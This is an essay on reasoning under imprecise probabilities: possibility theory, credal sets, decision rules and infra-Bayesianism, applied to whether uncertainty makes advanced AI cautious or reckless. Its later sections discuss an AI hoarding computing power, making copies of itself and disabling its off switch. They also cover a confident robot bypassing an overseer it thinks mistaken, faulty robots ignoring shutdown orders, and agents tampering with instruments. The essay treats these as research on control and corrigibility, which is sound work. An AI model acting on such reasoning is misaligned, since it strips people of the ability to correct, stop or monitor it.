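Suppose the company considers only a moderate profit, at rank 0, and a small loss, at rank 1, so it believes it will make a profit. Each cancelled order has rank 1 if the profit is coming and rank 0 if the loss is. After one cancellation, the ranks add up to 1 for both outcomes. Subtracting the lowest rank leaves both at 0, so the company has no belief either way. After another cancellation, the profit has rank 1 and the loss has rank 0, so the company believes it will make a loss.

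Spohn mainly criticizes Shackle for never defining how surprising one event would be given another, which left his theory without a full account of learning. Spohn also rejects Shackle's maximum grade of surprise, because no later evidence can make an outcome less surprising once it has reached that grade.

Ranks are closely related to possibilities. If rank 1 corresponds to a possibility of 1/2, rank 2 to 1/4 and so on, adding ranks is the same as multiplying possibilities. Ranks also behave like orders of magnitude of probability, as if rank 1 meant a probability of one in a thousand and rank 2 one in a million. But if a thousand independent dangers each have a probability of 1/1,000, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will happen, whereas if each has rank 1, the prospect that at least one will happen still has rank 1. Spohn proves the match with probability only for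 infinitesimal units, which are so small that no finite number of them adds up to an ordinary positive number. He accepts that probabilities are closely tied to frequencies, and sees no reasonable way to handle statistical data with ranks.

### Possibility as a limit on probability

According to *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001), the idea that a possibility is an upper limit on a probability, and a necessity a lower limit, goes back to a 1982 proposal by Robin Giles. On this reading, the company's first three grades describe a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives moderate profit at least 0.3 and large profit at most 0.3. The Bayesian's original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 belong to this set.

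This explains why the grades can stay the same when the list of outcomes grows. If 0.7 is only an upper limit on the probability of a small loss, a new outcome can take some of that probability without breaking the limit. Critics can fairly conclude that numerical possibility theory is a simple kind of imprecise probability, not a replacement for probability. The translation doesn't work for the version that only ranks outcomes, because its numbers give only their order.

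Most credal sets have no exact equivalent among possibility measures. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, notes that most alternatives to probability theory include ordinary probabilities as a special case, but possibility measures can't represent even a fair coin exactly. They must give at least one outcome a grade of 1, and neither side of the coin has a probability above 0.5. They also can't exactly represent Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Red has a probability of 1/3, and black and yellow can each have at most 2/3, so no colour can have a grade of 1.

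Replacing probabilities with possibility grades loses the most information when frequencies are known. Suppose records of thousands of similar factories gave three outcomes probabilities of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second outcome is a small loss. The tightest possibility grades that keep the outcomes in this order are 1, 0.4 and 0.1. A ticket that pays $100 if the small loss occurs is worth exactly $30 under the probabilities, but the grades only bound its value between $0 and $40.

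### Betting with possibilities

An agent that treated its possibility grades as prices would lose money. Using the original grades, it would pay $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if there is a moderate profit, $70 for one that returns $100 if there is a small loss, and $30 for one that returns $100 if there is a large profit. It would spend $200 and get back $100.

On Giles's reading, the agent avoids this by using necessities as its buying prices and possibilities as its selling prices. It pays at most $30 for the ticket on moderate profit and nothing for the others. Pricing this way protects it, like other agents with credal sets, from a sure loss, but also makes it refuse many good bets.

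Dubois and colleagues offer another defence, in which the agent holds its beliefs as possibilities and converts them into probabilities when it has to bet. The gaps between grades become weights on successively larger groups of outcomes, and the agent splits each weight equally within its group. Grades of 1 for moderate profit, 0.7 for small loss and 0.3 for large profit put a weight of 0.3 on moderate profit alone, 0.4 on "moderate profit or small loss" and 0.3 on all three outcomes. Moderate profit then gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, small loss gets 0.3 and large profit gets 0.1, which are the Bayesian's original probabilities. Dubois and colleagues argue that people who bet alike can still believe different things, since even odds may come from known randomness or from complete ignorance.

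But the shrinking problem comes back as soon as the agent bets. When the company adds obsolescence at 0.5, the same method gives probabilities of about 0.54 for moderate profit, 0.24 for small loss, 0.14 for obsolescence and 0.08 for large profit. The odds of moderate profit against small loss also rise from 2 to 1 to about 2.24 to 1, although the company has learned nothing about either outcome.

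Splitting the weights equally is a form of the principle of indifference, so the result depends on how the agent describes the outcomes. If the company counts small losses from high costs and small losses from low prices as separate outcomes, each with a possibility of 0.7, the betting probability of a small loss rises from 0.3 to about 0.42.

The converted probabilities can also conflict over time. With the original three outcomes, the company's odds imply a probability of 0.75 for a small loss if moderate profit is ruled out. But if the company updates its possibilities by the product rule when it learns this, then converts them again, it gets about 0.79. A trader could buy a ticket on a small loss from the company for $75, refundable if the profit is moderate, and sell it back for almost $79 once moderate profit is ruled out. A small side bet on moderate profit would guarantee the trader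 a gain. Like the maxmin agent, the company could protect itself by committing in advance to the prices it will use later.

### What a data-rich superintelligence would use them for

Grades of possibility would add little where a superintelligence had plenty of relevant data, because probabilities become more informative than grades as evidence narrows a credal set to one distribution. A superintelligence might also face fewer crucial experiments than people do. Shackle allowed that the largest firms might pool many different investments, much as an insurer pools accidents. An AI running ten thousand ventures could treat a decision that would ruin a single founder as one case in a series, but it could not do this with a choice that changed the conditions for all ten thousand at once.

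A superintelligence might still use possibilities to save computation. A possibility measure on 100 outcomes needs 100 numbers, while a general set of upper limits on probability needs one for nearly every combination of outcomes, or about 10³⁰. The superintelligence could use the possibility grades to sort scenarios quickly and decide which to examine more closely. Dubois and Prade also label the statements in a computer's knowledge base with necessities, so that a conclusion is as certain as its least certain premise. *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) builds possibility and necessity measures into a logic for describing how systems can behave over time.

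The weakest-premise rule can make long arguments look too strong. Ten premises that each have a necessity of 0.9 support a conclusion with a necessity of 0.9, but ten independent premises that each have a probability of 0.9 are all true only about 35 per cent of the time. Dubois and Prade describe a refinement that keeps a list of the weak premises, so that a proof with one weak premise counts as stronger than a proof with several.

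A superintelligence could also combine probabilities with possibilities. *Quantitative possibility theory*, a page from IRIT, the institute where Dubois and Prade work, recommends this when uncertainty comes partly from natural variation and partly from missing knowledge. To judge whether an old dam will fail, for example, an AI could use probabilities for rainfall, which has a long record, and possibilities for the strength of concrete that nobody has tested. It would then not have to invent a probability distribution for the concrete. The result is a range of failure probabilities, which a general credal set could also provide. Testing the concrete would narrow the range.

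When no such test is available for a new kind of decision, numerical grades can be as arbitrary as sharp credences. A ranking needs less justification, since an AI might have good reason to think ruin less possible than a small loss but no reason to choose a number for either. But the ranking alone wouldn't determine how large a gain would justify risking ruin.

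## Which decision rules are cautious when probabilities are not sharp?

An agent with a credal set or possibility grades needs a decision rule as well as beliefs to choose. Some rules make an agent that is unsure of the probabilities hold back, but others don't, even for the same gamble and the same beliefs.

Suppose a project gains $100 if it succeeds and loses $100 if it fails, while staying out gives $0. If the probability of success is p, the project's expected value in dollars is 200p − 100. The agent's evidence allows any p from 0.3 to 0.8, so the expected value ranges from −$40 to +$60.

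### One gamble, several rules

A sharp agent with a credence of 0.55 in success, the middle of the range, expects to gain $10 and takes the gamble. The maxmin agent declines because its worst-case expected value is −$40, which is less than the $0 it gets by staying out. It would still decline if the top of the range rose to 0.99, because it ignores the best case.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If the agent puts a weight w on the best case and 1 − w on the worst, the project is worth 60w − 40(1 − w), or 100w − 40. With a weight of 0.5 the project is worth $10 and the agent acts, but with 0.3 it is worth −$10 and the agent declines. Hill puts the weight on the worst case instead, so an agent with a weight of 0.3 in his notation is bold.

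Hurwicz's rule can explain a pattern that maxmin can't. Most people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn when there are two colours, but Hill reports that they tend to prefer it when there are ten. Suppose an agent thinks the share of any colour in the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 1, and puts a weight of 0.3 on the best case. A $100 bet on that urn is then worth $30 to it. The same bet on the known urn is worth $50 with two colours and $10 with ten, so the agent switches urns as people tend to.

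Under the minimax regret rule, the agent chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Acting falls short by at most $40, when p is 0.3, and staying out by at most $60, when p is 0.8, so the agent acts. If it could leave the choice to a weighted coin, it would act with probability 0.6, which limits the expected shortfall to $24 at either end of the range.

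Oddly, adding an option that the agent doesn't take can change what this rule recommends. Suppose the agent can also bet against the project, winning $100 if it fails and losing $100 if it succeeds. That bet is worth $40 when p is 0.3 and −$60 when p is 0.8. The largest shortfall is now $80 for acting, $60 for staying out and $120 for betting against, so the agent stays out.

Maximality permits both acting and staying out, because neither is better across the whole range. Levi's related rule, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set, and it also permits both here. The two rules give different answers if staying out costs $5 and the agent can bet either way. At every probability, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least $0, so staying out is never best and Levi's rule forbids it. Maximality still permits it, because neither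 bet is better than staying out at every probability.

When maximality permits several options, the agent needs some other way to choose. Bewley proposed in the 1986 discussion paper *Knightian Decision Theory* that it should keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. Under this rule, the agent stays out of the project if it has not started and continues if it has.

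*Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that Bewley added this "inertia" to keep an agent's successive choices from contradicting one another. Inertia stops the money pump that turned $41 into $40 by way of a ticket. The ticket isn't better than $41 under every distribution, so the agent never gives up the money for it. The drawback is that two agents with identical beliefs and goals can go on doing opposite things because they started in different places.

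### When staying out is not safe

Suppose staying out costs $50, perhaps because the project is a repair to a failing machine. Even the project's worst case, −$40, is better than losing $50, so the maxmin agent acts. Agents using the other rules also act, and Bewley's agent gives up its status quo.

The rules disagree again if nobody knows how bad it would be to leave the machine alone. Suppose the expected value of staying out could be anything from −$60 to $0, whatever the project's chance of success. The maxmin agent acts, because the worst expected value is −$40 if it acts and −$60 if it stays out, although staying out might be $40 better. Its beliefs about the project are the same as when it refused the gamble.

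| Rule | Staying out pays $0 | Staying out costs $50 | Staying out is worth −$60 to $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp credence of 0.55 | Act | Act | Act |
| Maxmin | Stay out | Act | Act |
| Hurwicz, 0.5 on the best case | Act | Act | Act |
| Hurwicz, 0.3 on the best case | Stay out | Act | Act |
| Minimax regret | Act | Act | Act |
| Maximality | Either | Act | Either |
| Bewley's inertia | Keep the status quo | Act | Keep the status quo |

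The rules also agree more as the range of probabilities narrows. If p lies between 0.54 and 0.56 and staying out pays $0, the project is worth between $8 and $12, and every rule recommends acting. If p lies between 0.44 and 0.46, every rule recommends staying out, and an agent with a sharp credence of 0.45 would stay out too. Imprecision therefore allows the rules to disagree, but it does not make an agent cautious by itself. The agent's caution also depends on its rule and on what happens if it does nothing.

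### Caution as a separate assumption

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it applied the maxmin rule to some set of distributions. Under one of these axioms, uncertainty aversion, an agent that values two gambles equally must like a half-and-half mixture of them at least as much as either one. The mixture can hedge one gamble against the other, as buying both coin tickets did. An agent that doesn't care about hedging has no reason to accept the axiom.

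Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, show where caution enters by distinguishing two kinds of rational choice. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the chooser that it is wrong. They represent objective rationality with Bewley's rule, which requires an option to be at least as good under every distribution. In the original gamble, nobody can prove that acting is better or worse than staying out.

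To get from there to maxmin, Gilboa and colleagues add an axiom called Caution, which requires the agent to choose a certain option over an uncertain one unless there is a compelling case for the uncertain one. They call this "a much more demanding assumption" than their others. Without it, an agent could accept that the evidence allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.8 and still apply maxmin to a smaller range, such as 0.52 to 0.7. The project would then be worth at least $4, and the agent would act.

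### Stakes and second-order probabilities

The maxmin agent treats large and small gambles alike, so if it refuses to risk $100 on the project, it also refuses to risk $1 or $1 million at the same odds. Hill thinks an agent should need more confidence in its beliefs when more is at stake. He represents confidence with nested ranges of probabilities. An agent might be fairly confident that p is between 0.54 and 0.56, but very confident only that it is between 0.3 and 0.8. It could then accept the $1 gamble using the narrow range and refuse the $1 million gamble using the wide one.

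The smooth ambiguity model, published by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji in 2005, assigns probabilities to the possible values of a probability. Suppose the agent gives a 50 per cent chance each to p being 0.3 and 0.8. The expected value is then either −$40 or +$60, and these average to $10, the same as for the sharp agent. The model transforms each expected value before averaging. If the transformation doubles losses and leaves gains alone, the average is 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 60 = −10, so the agent stays out.

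Economists like this model partly because, unlike maxmin, it separates what an agent believes from how much the agent dislikes uncertainty. But the model requires an exact probability for each candidate value of p, and someone with no grounds for saying that p is 0.55 may have no better grounds for giving 0.3 and 0.8 an even chance. Hill also reports the criticism that the model accounts for thin evidence by adjusting the agent's attitude to uncertainty, when evidence should affect the agent's beliefs.

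### Plans that an agent abandons

An agent that chooses well at one moment may still fail to carry out its plans. A maxmin agent can plan to buy whichever coin ticket a fair flip selects, then refuse after seeing the result. Hill calls such problems "the main battleground between Bayesianism and critics".

The 2020 essay *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by the AI safety researchers Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, gives an example with a fair coin. An agent sees the coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is playing one of two games, but has no probability for either. In Copy, it earns 1 point for saying what the coin shows and nothing otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

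Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. Saying what the coin shows earns 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. A maxmin agent therefore plans to always say "tails".

Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent updates each game and starts afresh, "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" would now make it switch, although before the flip it would have judged that a bad trade.

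Appel and Kosoy solve this by having the agent keep counting what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That half of the plan contributes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent adds these amounts to half its earnings on heads, because heads had a probability of 0.5. Saying "heads" now totals 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, and saying "tails" totals 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the flip, so the agent says "tails".

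In general, each member of the agent's set becomes a probability distribution with two extra numbers, and the agent values a plan under it as

λ × (expected reward) + b.

The scale λ shrinks when the distribution gave a low probability to what the agent has seen. If one distribution gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the first now has 50 times the scale of the second, whereas the naive method gives them equal weight. The offset b records the value of the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

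This keeps plans consistent, but it mixes beliefs with goals, because b is an amount of reward. Two agents that start with the same set and see the same evidence can end up with different sets if their goals differ. The agent must also work out what it would have done in situations that never arose.

### Learning in a world larger than the agent's hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism because guarantees that a Bayesian will eventually predict well usually assume that the truth is among its hypotheses. An agent inside the world can't count on that.

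*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of an agent whose forecasts never settle, however much data it collects. The agent assumes that it is watching flips of a biased coin, and spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias. But the results come as 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. By the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up.

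An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set that describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second coin toss lands heads and leave the other tosses open. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the full pattern is too complex for the agent to represent. The agent can give its hypotheses ordinary prior probabilities and learn which ones fit. It assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open, so it need not act as if every conceivable disaster were certain.

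The same essay describes a bettor, Bob, who faces Omega, an opponent that can predict his answers. There are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a "yes", and Omega chooses which to ask. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He assumes that Omega's choice doesn't depend on what he would answer. Whatever fixed probabilities he uses, one of the two answers looks at least 50 per cent likely, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times in four, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

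An infra-Bayesian bettor's credal set includes every way Omega might choose its questions. For any pair of answers, some member of the set gives a loss, so the bettor refuses to bet. A Bayesian could refuse too if one of its hypotheses said that Omega picks questions to suit the answers. Either bettor could instead gain 5 cents a round on average by answering with a coin flip that Omega can't foresee. The infra-Bayesian's advantage is that it doesn't need to guess Omega's method.

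### What the guarantees promise

In 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* described the provable guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners as "pretty weak". *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave stronger ones. It studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between options whose results come from credal sets (sets of probability distributions), and proves limits on the agent's losses in many natural cases.

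*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to a much wider class of problems. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and may respond to the agent's past behaviour. Regret here is the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. In one standard type of problem, earlier research had limited total regret to an amount that grows with the number of rounds to the power 2/3. The paper's limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the first limit is proportional to 10,000 and the second to 1,000, apart from factors that depend on problem size. Under both limits, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

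Regret here is a forgiving standard because it compares the agent with a guarantee, not with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the agent can take the original gamble every day, and its only hypothesis is that p stays between 0.3 and 0.8. The most it can guarantee itself is $0. If it stays out forever, it therefore has no regret, even if p is always 0.8 and it misses $60 a day. If it also has the hypothesis that p stays between 0.6 and 0.8, and this is true, the guarantee rises to $20 a day, and a low-regret agent must eventually earn at least about that much. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore still needs good hypotheses. They can be less detailed than a Bayesian's, but vaguer hypotheses give weaker guarantees.

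Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working agent that stores only the members of its set that can affect a worst case. When given a single distribution, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

The main test gives the agent two options. One gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other gives 1 point with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the option more likely to give a point also sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. Each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

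When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability of 0.99 did equally well, but one that started with 0.01 suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6 points. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability had a median regret of 0.4 points and suffered a catastrophe in 1.5 per cent of runs.

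The Bayesian's failure depended on its very low prior for a risky world. The reported losses imply that the trap goes off about once in 100 choices. In a risky world, the option that usually scores higher is therefore worse by about 9.6 points per choice on average, while in a safe world it is better by 0.4. A Bayesian that has worked out which option usually scores higher should avoid it if its credence in a risky world is above 0.4 / (0.4 + 9.6), or 4 per cent. A sharp agent with a credence of 0.1 would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one, and in mostly safe worlds its caution would have lost it about as many points.

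## Would irreducible uncertainty make advanced AI cautious or reckless?

Suppose an AI agent has designed a bacterium that eats plastic waste at sea. Releasing it is worth 100 to the agent if it works as intended and −10,000 if it spreads out of control. Nobody has ever released anything like it, so there are no similar cases to learn from. The main theories of uncertainty disagree about what the agent would do.

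### What each tradition predicts

A sharp Bayesian needs no special rule to be careful here, because the possible loss is so large. Releasing the bacterium has a positive expected value only if the credence in disaster is below 1 in 101. Information also has value. If a sealed trial costs 5 and would show for certain whether the bacterium is safe, running it is the best option for any credence in disaster between 0.0005 and 0.95. An agent with a credence of 0.001 would run the trial, but would release the bacterium if no trial were possible.

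An agent with a credence of 0.0001 would release it untested. If that figure came from a bad prior, the agent could not detect the mistake from its own calculations. A sharp Bayesian who fears reckless AI mostly fears confident errors like this, including giving no probability to disasters the agent has never thought of.

Knight's theory gives more reason to expect boldness. His entrepreneurs act on judgements they can't check against similar cases, and some of them profit. An AI that ran a company this way would act on its own judgement of the bacterium. But a failed bacterium would harm everyone who depends on the sea, whereas much of the loss from a failed factory falls on its owner.

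Keynes's investors assume that the present will continue, copy the majority, or hold money. An agent that behaved like them while cleaning up plastic would go on using nets and keep its resources uncommitted. This is cautious only while using nets is the convention. If a few other agents released bacteria to break down the plastic and nothing went wrong for a year, thousands of agents that copied one another might do the same within a week.

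In Shackle's theory, a decision-maker compares the most striking gain with the most striking loss. If the agent weighed these by the same formula as the investor choosing between projects, a loss of 10,000 with a surprise of 9.9 out of 10 would get only as much attention as an unsurprising gain of 100. The agent would ignore a disaster it judged impossible.

Kay and King would have the agent look for a plan that still works if its account of the bacterium is wrong. For example, it could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that only people supply. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that, when nobody can list the possible outcomes, AI combine rules of thumb with an awareness of what it doesn't know and a willingness to defer. A leading cardiologist defers in this way when consulting a junior colleague who knows more about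 a patient's history.

Maximality does not determine whether an agent will be cautious or reckless. Suppose no trial is possible and the agent's credal set puts the probability of disaster anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.05. Releasing the bacterium then has an expected value between −405 and about 99, so the agent may release it or leave it in the laboratory. Maximality would permit almost any act with far-reaching effects in the same way, because a wide credal set contains some distributions under which the distant effects are good and others under which they are bad. The agent's choice would depend on something else, such as a preference for the status quo or a duty not to cause harm.

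### Cautious for whom?

A cautious agent protects what it values, which may not include people's safety. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of computing power to finish a task and doesn't know how much of its supply it will lose. A maxmin agent will secure 20 units if the worst case it considers is losing half, and 100 if the worst case is losing nine tenths. Wider uncertainty makes it take more, and in the second case it leaves none for anyone else if only 100 units exist.

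By the same reasoning, an AI has grounds to make spare copies of itself, stockpile money and control anything it can't predict, including people. It also has grounds to disable its own off switch, because being switched off is one way it could fail. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that self-preservation is likely to be a subgoal even for a machine that is indifferent to its own survival.

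Kay and King's advice to keep reserves is good for a bank, because a bank that survives a crisis protects its customers as well as its owners. The advice is much less reassuring when the agent following it competes with people for the same resources. An agent with sharp probabilities would also build reserves, but it would stop once adding more was no longer worthwhile in expectation. A maxmin agent that cared only about finishing its task would have no such reason to stop until it was safe in its worst case.

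An agent that plans for the worst case may find it safest to take few resources if people might respond to hoarding by shutting it down. This restraint depends on people being able to stop the agent, so it would weaken as the agent became more powerful.

### Uncertainty about goals

An agent that is certain of its goal but unsure about the facts has a reason to collect evidence and build up reserves, but no reason to let people overrule its goal. If it is unsure what people want, it has a reason to consult them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this uncertainty in a game between a person and a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for the person. The robot can act at once, propose the action and let the person switch it off, or switch itself off.

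Suppose the robot thinks an action would be worth 10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 2.5. If the robot proposes the action first, and the person allows it only if it is good for them, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

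But if the person decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 4.2 − 1.8 = 2.4, and the robot does better to act at once. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate. At a probability of 0.95, it will bypass a person who is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Sometimes the robot should bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

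More data could therefore make a superintelligence less willing to defer, because it would learn what people want and become more confident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats another of the group's warnings, that an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from the other source and then decide. A superintelligence with records of what billions of people have said and bought would have many such sources.

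Developers often train AI by showing people pairs of answers and making them pick one. Someone who can't rank two answers may choose differently on different days. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, that such a person will look irrational to a robot, which weakens its reason to defer to them. The researchers propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options. They also prove that a robot will stay under the supervision of boundedly rational people only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what those people want.

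*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent learning people's preferences will obey shutdown requests if four conditions hold. Two of them are that people request a shutdown only when one is needed and that the agent knows what they have observed.

### When the agent is uncertain about the wrong thing

The off-switch game argument works only if the agent's uncertainty includes the mistake its designers made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game where a safe action is worth 1 to the person and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct, and the robot has to learn it. In a tenth of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

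The faulty robot is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it prefers the risky action whichever value is correct, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. In 5 per cent of games the person loses 50, which averages 2.5 per game. They can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average whatever orders they give.

If programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the game becomes worth playing, because the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which it must obey. Hadfield-Menell's theorem remains true, but it assumes that the prior and the description of how preferences might vary are correct, and people want an off switch largely because they may have got these wrong.

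Benavoli and colleagues propose that the robot give shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at its task could justify disobeying one. This would not depend on the robot remaining uncertain, but they acknowledge that such a priority is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

### Agents that respect precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make an agent avoid disasters that its designers can't describe. Their agent starts with a prior over a very large set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This applies the maxmin rule to a set of models that the agent builds from its own sharp credences.

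Pessimism discourages trying anything new, so the agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a system already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The more this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case, the more likely the agent is to let the mentor choose. It always lets the mentor choose if its worst case is zero reward.

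Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of its asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For each such event, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish this model from the truth before the event, because both predict the same observations. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, assigns a worst-case value of zero to any action that would cause the event, and does something else or asks the mentor.

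The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior of the frightening version as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, an agent with β = 0.95 has an upper limit of 500, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can grow if the mentor controls the agent for a long time first, since the agent will learn from that experience.

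Pessimism of this kind would discourage an agent from taking an unprecedented share of the world's computing power or disabling an off switch for the first time, because either action would have a worst-case value of zero. But a very pessimistic agent would also leave the first cure for Alzheimer's disease to the mentor. The protection against a type of event also ends once it has happened. After the mentor has caused an oil spill, the agent has a precedent for spills, though not for one larger than any before.

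The proof assumes that the agent's models include a correct model of the world and a correct model of the mentor. The "unknown unknowns" in the title are therefore unknown to the designers, not to the agent. The agent also takes too much computation to build except with very simple models, so a real machine would need an approximation. Cohen and Hutter leave open whether the guarantee would still hold for one.

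### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assign caution to a separate system that checks an agent's proposed actions. The checker gives a probability to each of many theories of the world. It searches for a plausible theory under which the action has a high probability of causing harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

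Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.001 under the first, 0.01 under the second and 0.5 under the third. The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.012, so a checker that blocks actions when this average exceeds 0.05 would allow the action. One of Bengio and colleagues' methods instead uses the theory with the highest product of its own probability and its probability of harm. Here that is the third theory, whose 0.5 chance of harm exceeds the threshold, so the checker would block the action.

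They prove that if the data are independent samples from a fixed process, then after enough samples the theory picked this way does not underestimate the probability of harm. For other data, they use a set of theories. The checker ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm.

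In the example, α = 0.01 keeps all three theories and blocks the action, while α = 0.05 drops the third and allows it. The right α depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows outside a test.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten options, where an unknown pattern determined each option's average reward and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible patterns with equal priors, so guaranteeing safety with 95 per cent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, a checker with α close to zero blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With middling values of α, it did about as well as a checker that averaged the theories.

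Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also assume that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability. If none of the checker's theories includes the way a bacterium might spread, they may all predict that releasing it is safe.

A related difficulty is that one theory might predict when harm happens and another when instruments record it. Both fit the evidence equally well while the instruments work, but if an agent tampers with the instruments, the data will fit the second theory better, even though it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the set and treating the first act of tampering as harm, which the checker could then try to prevent.

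### How language models choose

Researchers have begun to measure how today's models respond to unknown odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave several small open-weight models a version of Ellsberg's problem. The known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn held 50 in an unspecified mix. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The researchers also altered two of the models to respond as if sad, and one of the techniques they used made both models more willing to bet on the unknown urn.

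Other tests suggest that models' caution depends heavily on wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports 11,519 choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, a model could preserve $200,000 of a $600,000 fund for certain, or take a 10 to 50 per cent chance of preserving all of it. In others, the chance was exactly one in three. Each scenario had two versions, one describing what the choice would save and the other what it would lose.

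With no further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording was about losses. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of choosing it fell from 84 per cent to 5 per cent. When the models could read up to four cards of extra detail, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66.

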